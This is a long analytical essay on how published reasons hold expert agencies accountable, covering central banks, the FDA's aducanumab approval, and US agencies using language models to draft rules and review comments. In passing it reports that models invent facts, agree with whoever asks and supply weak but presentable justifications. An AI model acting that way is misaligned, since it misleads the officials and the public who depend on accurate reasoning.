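Downey's proposal seems to bring back the problem delegation was supposed to solve. A promise of low inflation is less credible if next year's legislature can cancel it. In her concurrence in *Cook*, Jackson relied on the general argument about commitment, citing a brief by former Treasury secretaries.

Turkey shows what can happen without such a commitment. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large interest rate rise. By October 2022 official inflation was about 85 percent. The war in Ukraine and other factors contributed, but few countries with similar energy costs had inflation nearly as high.

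This is strong evidence against letting politicians fire governors over interest rates, and Drechsel's findings are evidence against letting them apply pressure in private. Neither shows that a legislature should never reopen the mandate in public. When the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, long-term borrowing costs fell, although the chancellor kept the power to change the inflation target. Canada's government and central bank renew their inflation target every five years. New Zealand added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023, but kept its inflation target range at 1 to 3 percent throughout.

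These are stable countries whose governments mostly wanted low inflation, so the examples may not apply to a government that doesn't. A fixed timetable for reopening the mandate would help, because a legislature that could reopen it at any time might do so just before an election.

In the US, the larger obstacle may be that Congress cannot easily take back powers it has delegated. As Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, it can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president who benefits from that power will probably veto any bill to reclaim it. Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. It would face the same difficulty in enacting the options that the Congressional Research Service lists for the Federal Reserve, such as defining "cause" more precisely or specifying how a governor's hearing must work.

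## How reasons work when most people cannot follow them

Most voters would not notice if Congress changed the Federal Reserve's mandate. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a 2018 survey of Americans about what inflation rate the Federal Reserve was trying to achieve. Fewer than one in five gave the right answer, 2 percent, which the Federal Reserve had announced six years earlier. Almost 40 percent said 10 percent or more. This version of the survey had no "don't know" option, so many people were probably guessing, but people who don't know the target are unlikely to have read the Federal Reserve's minutes.

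If published reasons help a democracy control its experts, they must do so mostly through other readers.

### What the public takes in

Central banks have tried hard to reach ordinary people, with plain-language web pages, museums and music videos. *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on these efforts and finds some promise but many challenges. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, predicted in 2018 that central banks would keep trying and mostly fail. In the working-paper version of the review, Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues (2022) judged that he had been more right than wrong so far.

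In one Dutch survey, people marked eleven statements about the ECB's main objective as true or false and got fewer than five right on average, which is worse than random guessing. In another survey, only 6 percent of Germans could answer three simple multiple-choice questions about the ECB. American households tend to think that higher interest rates raise inflation, perhaps because they dislike both. Someone who believes this will blame the central bank when it raises rates to lower inflation.

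People have little reason to learn about monetary policy while inflation is low. The share of Britons with "no idea" what inflation would be in a year roughly doubled between the early 2000s and 2019, to nearly 20 percent. Google searches for "inflation" jumped when prices started rising quickly in 2021. So the public, like Congress, mostly starts paying attention after something has gone wrong.

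The news that does reach the public comes mainly from television and newspapers. Americans were almost 10 percentage points more likely to have heard news about the Federal Reserve on days when it announced a decision, but announcements without a press conference had no such effect. People who hear the news may still not understand it. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues found in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* that people who had heard about the Federal Reserve's 2020 change of strategy were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly.

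### One number against a page of reasons

The 2018 survey also included an experiment with nearly 20,000 people. Coibion and colleagues asked them what inflation they expected over the next 12 months, gave each randomly chosen group something different to read, and asked again. A control group read nothing. The table shows how much more each group changed its forecast than the control group did.

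| What people read | Change at once (percentage points) | Change after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year was 2.3% | −1.0 | No clear effect |
| The Federal Reserve's target is 2% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| The FOMC forecasts inflation of 1.9% | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| The full FOMC statement | −1.2 | No clear effect |
| A *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.4 | No clear effect |
| Petrol prices have risen | +1.5 | No clear effect |
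| The US population grew 2% in three years | −0.2 | No clear effect |

The full statement, including its reasons, had about the same effect as a single number. Readers may have just picked out the 2% figure. The placebo, a population figure, shows that merely seeing "2%" explains only a small part of the effect. After six months none of the reductions remained, and people who had been told the target had mostly forgotten it.

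The newspaper result is the most awkward one for anyone who relies on journalists to pass on reasons. The article was shorter and much clearer than the statement, yet it changed people's forecasts less than half as much. Coibion and colleagues think readers discounted it because of its source, and their respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends or social media. The wording may also have contributed. One of the two articles they used opened with the news that inflation was "creeping higher", and it lowered forecasts less than the other, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

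The experiment measured whether people changed a forecast, not whether they could tell a good reason from a bad one. A person who learns the target has learned the central bank's goal but nothing about its methods. Knowing the goal is still useful, because Tucker's division of labour, in which the public controls the goal and experts control the method, requires citizens to understand little more.

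### Whether simpler words help

The public might follow the reasons if experts wrote them better. In *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (2018), Bholat, Broughton and colleagues from the Bank of England and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, tested this on more than 2,000 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each person received one of four summaries of the same inflation report.

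The Bank's traditional summary had 879 words and required about 15 years of schooling to read, by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The simplest version had 407 words and required about five years. It addressed the reader as "you", replaced "inflation" with "rising prices", and explained how the fall in the pound affected the cost of a holiday abroad. Its readers scored over 40 percent higher on comprehension questions than readers of the traditional summary, according to the Behavioural Insights Team.

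This is a large improvement on an easy test. The main questions covered topics such as the MPC's job and its latest decision, but not whether the decision followed from the evidence. The median participant spent 72 seconds reading, too short for most people to finish even the simplest version. In her comment on the study, Istrefi (2019) points to a trade-off between simplicity and conveying the central bank's message.

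Later work suggests that difficult concepts are a bigger obstacle to understanding than difficult language. For *Getting through*, McMahon and Naylor (2023) wrote hypothetical central bank reports, varying the difficulty of the language and of the concepts separately, and gave them to 1,859 members of the public. Difficult concepts reduced people's understanding and their trust in the central bank, while difficult language had little or no effect. The same was true of people who had studied economics at university. When they applied their measures to the Bank of England's publications, McMahon and Naylor found that the language had become simpler but the concepts in some publications had become harder.

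The most encouraging recent result comes from the ECB's visitor centre in Frankfurt. *ECB visitors* (Jung, Mongelli and Scherf, 2025) covers 5,000 visitors at 117 talks between December 2022 and May 2025, each an hour long and followed by questions. After a talk on monetary policy, the share of visitors who expected inflation in line with the 2 percent target was 15 percentage points higher than in a control group. Among those who knew least beforehand, the difference was over 40 points.

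So people who know nothing about monetary policy can learn some of it from an expert who takes the time to explain it. But these visitors usually had some interest in economics already, and the researchers questioned them straight after the talk. The ECB receives just over 20,000 visitors a year, so it would need more than 17,000 years to talk to everyone in the euro area this way.

### The indirect route

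Citizens can benefit from reasons they never read if somebody else reads them and complains. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used this idea to explain why Congress seemed to neglect its duty to oversee agencies. They compared two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work for problems. With a "fire alarm", Congress gives outsiders the means to check on the agency, such as access to information and a right to sue, and waits for someone to complain.

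McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to constituents' complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, in which they look for problems themselves. Legislators on patrol would spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody. When a constituent complains, they know that a voter cares and will be grateful for help, and somebody else has already paid for the investigation.

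For published reasons, the route has four steps:

1. The agency publishes its reasons, with enough evidence for an outsider to check them.
2. A specialist reader, such as a rival expert or a litigant, finds a gap or a contradiction.
3. Someone turns the finding into a simpler claim that politicians or citizens can understand.
4. A forum with power over the decision takes up the claim and acts.

The third step seems the hardest, because the person who finds a mistake in a statistical model may be unable to explain it to a legislator. *The Limits of Transparency* (Heldt and Herzog, 2021) summarises an answer the philosopher Thomas Christiano gave in 2012, which relies on what he calls overlapping understanding. A toxicologist can explain a finding to a scientist on an agency's staff, who can explain it to an economist, who can explain it to a committee's staff, who can explain it to the committee's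 members. Each person understands enough of the next person's subject to ask sensible questions, and nobody has to understand everything.

Christiano adds that competition between parties gives each a reason to expose the other's false claims to expertise, and that experts who abuse their position should face sanctions. Without these pressures, a chain of explanation could pass on errors as easily as corrections.

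A legislator also has to decide which alarms to believe. In 1994 Arthur Lupia and McCubbins worked out that, roughly, a legislator can learn from someone who wants similar things, or who would lose something by lying or by raising the alarm at all. A lawsuit meets the last condition because it is expensive and the other side will attack every weak claim in it.

Between 2017 and 2019, President Trump criticised the Federal Reserve many times on Twitter. Blinder and colleagues cite research finding that these posts drew a larger and more favourable response than his others. In a randomised experiment by the economist Carola Binder, people who read such posts moved their long-run inflation expectations further from the Federal Reserve's target. An alarm raised in a social media post, which takes almost no effort to write, can therefore reach the public and change what people believe even when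 no specialist has checked the reasons.

### An alarm about an Alzheimer's drug

The case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, went through all four steps. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because the drug seemed unlikely to work. Biogen later announced that a fuller set of data showed a benefit at a high dose in one trial but not the other.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the question to a committee of outside advisers in November 2020 and published its briefing papers, which included an enthusiastic assessment by the agency's clinical reviewers and a long dissent by one of its statisticians. The advisers, most of them neurologists and statisticians, agreed with the dissent. Ten voted against accepting the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted in favor.

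In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, but on a different ground. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to help them. But at the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not relying on amyloid in this way. As in State Farm, a reader could find the problem by comparing the agency's statements from different times.

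Three of the advisers resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent US history. Few people can assess a trial that stopped early, but almost anyone can understand that the drug would cost $56,000 a year, that the advisers had voted against it, and that some of them quit when the FDA approved it.

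Two committees of the House of Representatives began an investigation. But the decisive forum was Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, which would have paid for most of the treatment. In April 2022 it limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Hardly anyone bought the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue it.

The published record does not fully explain the outcome, since Medicare had its own experts and the price alone would have made it look closely. The FDA never withdrew the approval, and its argument about amyloid was not absurd, since a later drug that also removes amyloid modestly slowed the disease. The advisers showed that the FDA had relied on a poorly supported reason, but this did not prove that the drug was useless. They had unusual help, because the agency had published its own statistician's objections.

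Many faults go unreported because the people they hurt have no specialist to read the stated reasons on their behalf. The same imbalance shows up in who comments on proposed rules.

### Experts who write for outsiders

All this assumes that having to give reasons does not make experts' work worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen disputes this in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). An expert's real reasons often depend on training that outsiders lack. Nguyen sees two likely results when experts have to justify their decisions to outsiders. They may decide on the real grounds and then make up others that sound better to the public, or they may avoid any decision that outsiders would not understand.

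Nguyen worries more about the second result because it involves no lie that anyone could expose. A charity that has to show donors low overheads may cut the research it needs to learn which projects work. Nguyen accepts that transparency can catch corruption and bias, but he argues that it also loses some expertise, and that people who demand more transparency usually overlook this loss.

Some evidence from central banks and regulators supports his argument, including NHTSA's retreat from safety standards to recalls and the Bank of England's unemployment threshold. The newest FOMC members cited many more numbers once they expected their words to be published. This could mean they prepared better, but numbers are also what outsiders can most easily count.

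Nguyen's argument is much weaker when the reader is another expert. EPA did not have to write its soot analysis so that everyone with asthma could understand it, and in State Farm the judges left the survey data to the agency. An expert who writes for a competent critic can give the real reasons in technical language. A simple summary can accompany them without doing much harm, unless officials begin to choose policies because they would look good in the summary.

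In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency and detailed performance targets had not made British institutions more trustworthy and sometimes encouraged evasion. She proposed "intelligent accountability", in which professionals would give an account of their work, in a form suited to that work, to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

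As with Bovens, publishing is not enough. Somebody also has to judge the material and tell the public the judgement, so that people don't have to work through the material themselves. Heldt and Herzog quote O'Neill's later formula, which calls for "informed and independent judgement of performance" and a clear account of that judgement.

O'Neill also thinks the aim should be trust in people who deserve it, not simply more trust. The simplest summary of the Bank of England's report improved readers' opinion of the Bank, but it would not have helped them notice if the Bank had been making a serious mistake that month.

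Her proposal answers much but not all of Nguyen's objection. Some expert judgement is hard to explain even to colleagues, and a non-expert forum still has to decide whether to believe the assessor. The proposal also requires competent, independent assessors, who may be hard to find.

### Too few critics, and too close

Heldt and Herzog argue that very few people can judge the ECB both knowledgeably and fairly. O'Neill had noted an old saying that those who know cannot judge fairly, and those who can judge fairly know too little. She thought it an exaggeration, but Heldt and Herzog think it is close to true of central banking.

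Macroeconomists are best able to criticise the ECB, but many trained in the same departments as its staff, write papers with them, depend on central banks for data and might like to work for one. Heldt and Herzog cite a count showing that, from 2006 to 2015, an average of 39 percent of articles in macroeconomics journals had at least one author from a central bank. Economists at private banks also understand monetary policy, but they usually have the same training, and their employers have money at stake.

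Members of the European Parliament are more independent. But Heldt and Herzog think these members have no incentive to study what the ECB does, because they cannot punish it.

An article is not wrong just because a co-author works at a central bank. *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), by Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor, offers more direct evidence of bias. It compares 54 studies of quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases) and finds that central bank researchers reported larger effects on output than academics did. Central bank economists who reported larger effects also tended to have better careers afterwards. These findings are correlations, and central bankers might have better data, but they are what one would expect if Heldt and Herzog were right.

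Their complaint applies less well to other agencies. The EPA's rules impose large costs on particular companies, which can afford to hire toxicologists and lawyers, so it has many competent critics. Its problem is that most of them are on the companies' side. Monetary policy spreads its harm over savers, tenants and people looking for work, few of whom lose enough to make it worth paying for a rival model of the economy.

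Even the ECB has had some outside critics with expertise. Bernd Lucke, one of the complainants in the German bond case, is an economics professor. The European Parliament also pays a panel of outside economists to write papers before its hearings with the ECB's president. But some of those economists come from the same small profession, and members of parliament have only about five minutes to use the papers.

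Heldt and Herzog propose to create critics deliberately by setting up an independent advisory board for the ECB. Most members would be experts nominated by civil society organisations. Some would know monetary policy, and others the fields it affects, such as consumer protection. Members would serve limited terms to keep them from growing too close to the ECB. They could see material that the ECB must keep from financial markets and explain the rest to the public.

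The proposal handles competence and independence fairly well but does not settle the board's powers, which could range from giving advice to vetoing some policies. A board with a veto would be another unelected body whose reasons someone else had to check, while a purely advisory board would depend on a parliament that can do little with its advice. It seems most useful for the board to publish its own assessment before each quarterly hearing, because this would at least give legislators better questions to ask.

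### Five conditions

Van 't Klooster writes that scholars do not yet understand well enough how effective central banks' accountability mechanisms are. Nobody has run an experiment in which some agencies had to give reasons and others did not. The available cases suggest five conditions under which reasons have disciplined experts, though the evidence is better for some conditions than for others.

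First, the reasons have competent readers who do not depend on the agency. Insurance companies found the gap in NHTSA's decision, and outside advisers found the gap in the FDA's. The members of the Bundestag who reviewed the ECB's documents in 2020 found no gap. These individual cases show that independent readers can find faults, but not that an agency without such readers makes worse decisions.

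The record must also reflect the actual reasons for the decision. The best evidence that this matters comes from 1993, when the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts of FOMC meetings. Newer members seem to have prepared more afterward. The Chenery rule similarly requires courts to judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Challengers showed that the stated reason was not the real one in the Supreme Court case over the census citizenship question, but they can rarely prove this.

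Third, laypeople need an outcome they can check for themselves. The survey experiments support this indirectly, since a single figure influenced people about as much as a page of explanation. The Bank of England's open letters depend on such a figure, and the tone of hearings also follows inflation. The risk is that officials pick an outcome because it is easy to check, as the Bank of England did with its 7 percent threshold.

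Reasons also need a forum that can act on them. The government brought back the requirement for passive restraints after the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's explanation, but the UK Parliament passed the employment bill even though the Regulatory Policy Committee had given red ratings to eight assessments of it. Formal power is not always necessary. Charlotte Hogg resigned after criticism from a committee that could not remove her, though her fault was one that every newspaper reader could understand.

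Finally, the decisions must be few enough for somebody to examine. Each year the FOMC makes eight interest rate decisions and the FDA approves about 50 new drugs. No study has isolated the effect of the number of decisions, so the support for this condition comes mostly from places where there were too many. In 2002 the US Justice Department faced a big backlog at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions. It let single board members uphold many more of those decisions without writing an opinion. The share of losing immigrants who went on to a federal court rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. In 2005 Judge Richard Posner noted that his court had reversed the board, at least in part, in 40 percent of the 136 cases it had decided on the merits over the past year. Courts never reviewed the cases of the roughly three-quarters of losing immigrants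 who did not go to court.

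## Agencies that already use AI to write their reasons

The Board of Immigration Appeals worked through its backlog partly by issuing decisions without reasons. An agency could instead use a language model, an AI system that writes text in response to instructions, to attach pages of reasons to every decision. Several US agencies are trying out AI in parts of their rulemaking, but outsiders have firm evidence about only some of these trials.

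| Agency | Use of AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Drafting proposed rules | Planned, according to records and employees; one draft reported |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Choosing rules to repeal | Documents show the pitch and the instructions to staff, but not the results |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Writing repeals | Reported without confirmation |
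| Department of the Treasury | Finding rules to rescind and drafting documents | The department reported the tool itself |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Analysing public comments | Reported to be in use in August 2026 |
| EPA | Sorting public comments | Announced by the agency |
| Department of Education | Reviewing public comments | Unknown; an advocacy group is suing for the records |

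### Plans, tools and one unpublished rule

In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft a rule. ProPublica, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees, reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. When he typed in a topic, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the rule itself.

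The presenter also reportedly said that most of what goes into the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons, is "word salad". The same department lost *State Farm* because its explanation did not address the option of requiring airbags alone.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need even a very good rule: "We want good enough." The department also has fewer employees to catch mistakes. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

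ProPublica identified one product of the plan, an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, from the account of a single employee who had attended a briefing. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim a marketing exercise.

The HUD tool, SweetREX, is named after Christopher Sweet, an associate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained. SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each of HUD's regulations. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

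But the instructions told HUD staff to treat elimination as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they thought a rule should stay. This reverses the usual duty under *State Farm*, which requires an agency to explain why it is repealing a rule.

The documents do not show whether HUD repealed anything as a result, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the tool, says it is unclear whether DOGE used it. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* states that DOGE did use SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and that the tool "reportedly" wrote all of the consumer bureau's repeals. The second claim would matter a great deal if true, but it needs better evidence.

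The Treasury includes its tool in its list of AI uses, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). On EPA's list, the planned uses look more impressive than the current ones. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counts 82 entries, many of them for ordinary tasks such as scheduling and comparing documents. EPA is also looking into AI that would screen scientific studies for quality, which could affect its reasons much more than a scheduling assistant would.

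### An explanation that nobody held

Suppose an agency's leaders decide in March to repeal a safety rule. In April an employee asks a model to justify the repeal and answer every likely objection, and in May the agency publishes the result. A court would compare the stated reasons with the evidence, and it might find them adequate even though nobody at the agency had believed them. The Chenery principle wouldn't help, because the agency gave its reasons on time. The ban on pretext would help only if a challenger could prove what had happened.

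Even before AI, agency lawyers often wrote preambles for decisions that somebody else had already made. But a convincing justification for a bad decision used to take skilled people several months, and some of them might have objected or told a reporter. A model can write the same document with little staff time, and the agency doesn't have to persuade anyone to write it.

One old answer is that the official who decides must have considered the matter. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the secretary of agriculture had set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read their evidence and arguments. The Supreme Court held that his order would be invalid if this were true, because "the one who decides must hear". He didn't have to attend the hearing, and subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence,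 but he had to consider it before deciding.

The principle has been hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said the trial court should not have let the agents' lawyers question the secretary about how he reached his decision. *Morgan* also concerned a proceeding that required a full hearing, and most notice-and-comment rules do not require one.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, derive a similar requirement from rulemaking law. Courts already expect an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain the model's assumptions and defend the model against criticism. They argue that an agency that relies on a language model must likewise explain why it chose that model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the results.

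Ascher and Lewis also point out that the APA lets an agency issue a rule only "after consideration" of what the public submitted. A federal appeals court has said that officials may violate this duty if they rely on "severely skewed" summaries by their staff. If a bad summary by an employee can invalidate a rule, a bad summary by a model presumably can too. DOGE had proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written repeal, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. They also quote the same court as insisting that responsibility for a decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer".

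Their point about comments looks stronger than the others because it rests on the text of the statute. They are less convincing when they suggest that a model might count as having a closed mind, which can disqualify an official from a rulemaking. By their own account, no challenger has ever met that test, and officials can ask a model for objections as easily as for support. They also rely on models' mistakes, such as inventing facts and agreeing with whoever is asking. Models have been improving quickly, so this part of the argument may not last, though the requirement that a person consider the matter would still apply even if models stopped making mistakes.

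No court had tested most of these arguments when *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) called them "reasonable—albeit untested". Ascher and Lewis also concede that an agency may never hand over a whole rulemaking to AI. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that people still have to do substantial work after using the tools, and EPA says that people supervise every stage of its comment processing.

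That leaves the question of how much human involvement is enough. Orbea and Froude suggest that courts examine AI use more closely in three situations: when Congress left the agency a lot of discretion, when the model did something substantive, such as drafting, and when the rule affects people's rights or safety. EPA's soot limit would fall under the first and third. A court should therefore worry if a model chose the limit, but much less if the model only found the page of a study that a toxicologist had asked for.

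An agency under time pressure can move from one situation to the other without anyone deciding to. An article on Notice & Comment about government contracts warns that officials in a hurry may start by consulting a model's ranking and end by adopting it. The file then contains a conclusion but no record that anyone compared the bids.

### The case that current law is enough

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the best-known argument that agencies can use machine learning under existing law, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They were writing before ChatGPT, about programs that use patterns in past data to predict things such as which workplaces are likely to have accidents. Because people decide what these programs should predict and for what purpose, Coglianese and Lehr treat them as tools that officials use, much like other statistical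 methods, and not as new bodies to which Congress has delegated power.

Their second article distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see what officials are doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to explain why they acted. Neither has ever been absolute in American law. They argue that an agency can satisfy the duty to explain by disclosing the program's goal, the kind of data it used and how well it performed in tests, even if nobody can say exactly how the program combined the data in a particular case.

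This argument is persuasive for predictions. If a program predicts that certain workplaces are dangerous, inspectors can visit them and count how often it was right. A preamble is much harder to test. An agency can check whether the citations are real and the figures correct, but it can't calculate an error rate for its explanation of why it acted. The argument therefore covers much of what agencies do with AI, but not the use the Transportation Department had in mind.

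Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that nothing in the APA forbids an agency to use a language model, and that courts mostly judge the rule on its face. A judge is unlikely to ask how the agency produced the published explanation if it fits the evidence and answers the main objections. The court will strike down the rule if the explanation fails on either count, whether a person or a model wrote it.

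They add that agencies already fell short of the ideal of listening and then deciding. Industry groups often comment to prepare for a lawsuit, and agencies more or less settle their rules before inviting comments. Contractors have been summarising comments for years. Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that they used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

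Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do, but this is a problem because a court that looks only at the published rule can't distinguish an agency that reasoned well from one that had a good model write its reasons. Jones and Ünel do see some legal risk, since a judge who already distrusts an agency's explanation may trust it even less after learning that AI wrote it. They advise agencies to have a model set out several options and the advantages of each, then choose one and explain why. An agency that adopts a model's only proposal may have failed to consider alternatives, which was the agency's fault in *State Farm*.

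### Reading and writing comments

The practical case for AI is easiest to make for public comments, because an agency may receive hundreds of thousands and must answer every significant one. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the CDC uses generative AI to analyse comments and that several other agencies are using or testing AI in rulemaking. If models made the work faster, agencies might also attempt some rules they now avoid because the justification would take years.

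DOGE's estimates of the savings are hard to believe. Its presentation at HUD claimed that staff needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that SweetREX could cut this to 2.4 hours. At 36 hours, staff would have spent at most 1.3 seconds on each comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted to finish quickly.

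Coglianese and Lehr's argument applies fairly well to a sorting program, because its errors can at least be measured. But rereading a small random sample of comments is a poor way to measure them when few comments are significant. Suppose 50,000 comments arrive, 40 of them significant, and staff reread 500 at random. On average they will find 0.4 of the significant comments, and about two times in three they will find none, so they would learn almost nothing about what the program had missed.

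Ascher suggests two better tests. An agency could run the program on an old rulemaking and compare the results with the summary its staff wrote at the time. It could also check whether the program picks up comments that staff have independently judged significant. Otherwise, he argues, an agency may be unable to verify the program's work without rereading everything, and it probably shouldn't use AI for a task like that. Mistakes are serious because a court can strike down a rule over one unanswered objection.

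Officials could also tell the software to ignore certain comments. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the July panel that an agency could simply have it drop every comment that mentions race or gender. He did not say that any agency had done this.

The public can use AI too. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. This doesn't prove that the comments changed any votes, and a regional board may well be more swayed by the number of comments than a federal agency would be. Still, an agency that has to look for 40 serious objections among a million AI-written letters will have little choice but to use AI to search them.

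Skerry, who works for Public Citizen, reports that some critics suspect AI will increase the number of comments but not their quality. That is quite possible, but AI could also help people who lack technical expertise. People who live near a factory, for example, seldom have engineers to comment for them. If AI gives a neighbourhood group a competent technical reading of a 300-page proposal for a few dollars, the group might find an error that the agency is then obliged to answer.

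### What writing does for the writer

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that explanation helps the people who make a rule as well as outsiders. She compares rulemaking to designing the criteria for software that makes decisions about large numbers of people. Officials, data scientists and subject specialists have to explain the criteria to one another while designing them. That is how they discover that a criterion doesn't measure what they intended or will go wrong in an unusual case. These conversations become harder when nobody can explain the software.

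Strandburg doesn't reject such tools. She accepts that designers can explain a great deal about a program even if its inner workings are obscure, which brings her fairly close to Coglianese and Lehr. She differs from them on what gets lost. They mostly ask whether the agency can give the public an adequate account, and she adds that producing the account can improve the decision.

The same reasoning applies to a preamble. Imagine an official at NHTSA in 1981 who has to write the paragraph explaining why the agency will not require airbags. She looks for the reason, finds that the file doesn't contain one, and goes to see her boss. A model with the same assignment would very likely write the paragraph anyway. Ascher quotes the administrative law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He also notes that language models tend to supply weak but presentable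 arguments when users ask for them. Such an argument would make the published rule harder to attack without making it any better.

Skerry cites Tara Aida's related argument that the APA treats written text as a proxy for intellectual engagement. A long and careful response to comments used to be decent evidence that someone had read them, because there was no easier way to produce one.

This account of how writing helps is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements, and an agency could use a model to recover some of the benefit. If the official had asked a model to criticize her draft, the response would probably have included airbags. Ascher recommends using models this way, and also instructing them to flag uncertainty and give the best opposing case. But an agency has little reason to do this if its leaders only want work that is "good enough."

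### The ChatGPT grants case

In May 2026 a federal court had to decide to whom an AI model's reasons should be attributed. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, was about grants and not a rule, but an agency might try the government's defence in a rulemaking.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two young DOGE employees gave ChatGPT short descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum hoped to create an "inclusive" experience. It also flagged a documentary on the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed scores of Black people in Louisiana, because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers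 and ended more than 1,400 grants.

The government said the exchange with ChatGPT was only context and had not tainted the final decisions. The court disagreed, holding that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection.

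An agency will therefore have difficulty blaming the software. The court did not have to decide how much human review would have been enough, because there had been almost none. It also applied the Constitution rather than the APA's test for adequate reasons.

The case also complicates the worry that AI-written explanations give reasons no official held. Challengers can rarely prove an official's real motive, but here the government had typed it into a chatbot. A log of instructions and answers may be a more accurate record of why an agency acted than any preamble. Officials therefore have a strong reason not to keep the logs, just as outsiders have a strong reason to ask for them.

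### What stays off the record

A citizen who suspects that AI wrote a rule has few ways to find out. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, recommends asking in a public comment. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did so when the government proposed a rule stripping some civil servants of protection against dismissal. Its questions included:

- which AI product the agency used, and how it bought it,
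- what instructions and documents staff gave the product,
- what the product wrote, and what staff did with it,
- how staff checked the output, and
- whether anyone outside the agency took part.

Ascher argues that the law already requires agencies to disclose the important data behind a rule and the assumptions in their computer models. Kavanaugh has questioned this duty, so it may be hard to extend. Ascher admits that it might not cover every use of AI, but he thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure. Jones and Ünel would go further and let the public comment on the choice of model and on how staff reviewed its output.

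Agencies have been slow to answer freedom-of-information requests. The National Student Legal Defense Network asked the Education Department whether it used AI to analyse comments, got no answer and sued in October 2025. Skerry writes that the department appears to have done so, but the complaint (Student Defense, 2025) says only that departments "may" use AI this way. The group filed more suits in June 2026 over five further requests, two of them about rulemaking. Agencies are legally required to respond within 20 business days, but Student Defense (2026) says about three months had passed. Congress also requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but HUD's list does not mention SweetREX.

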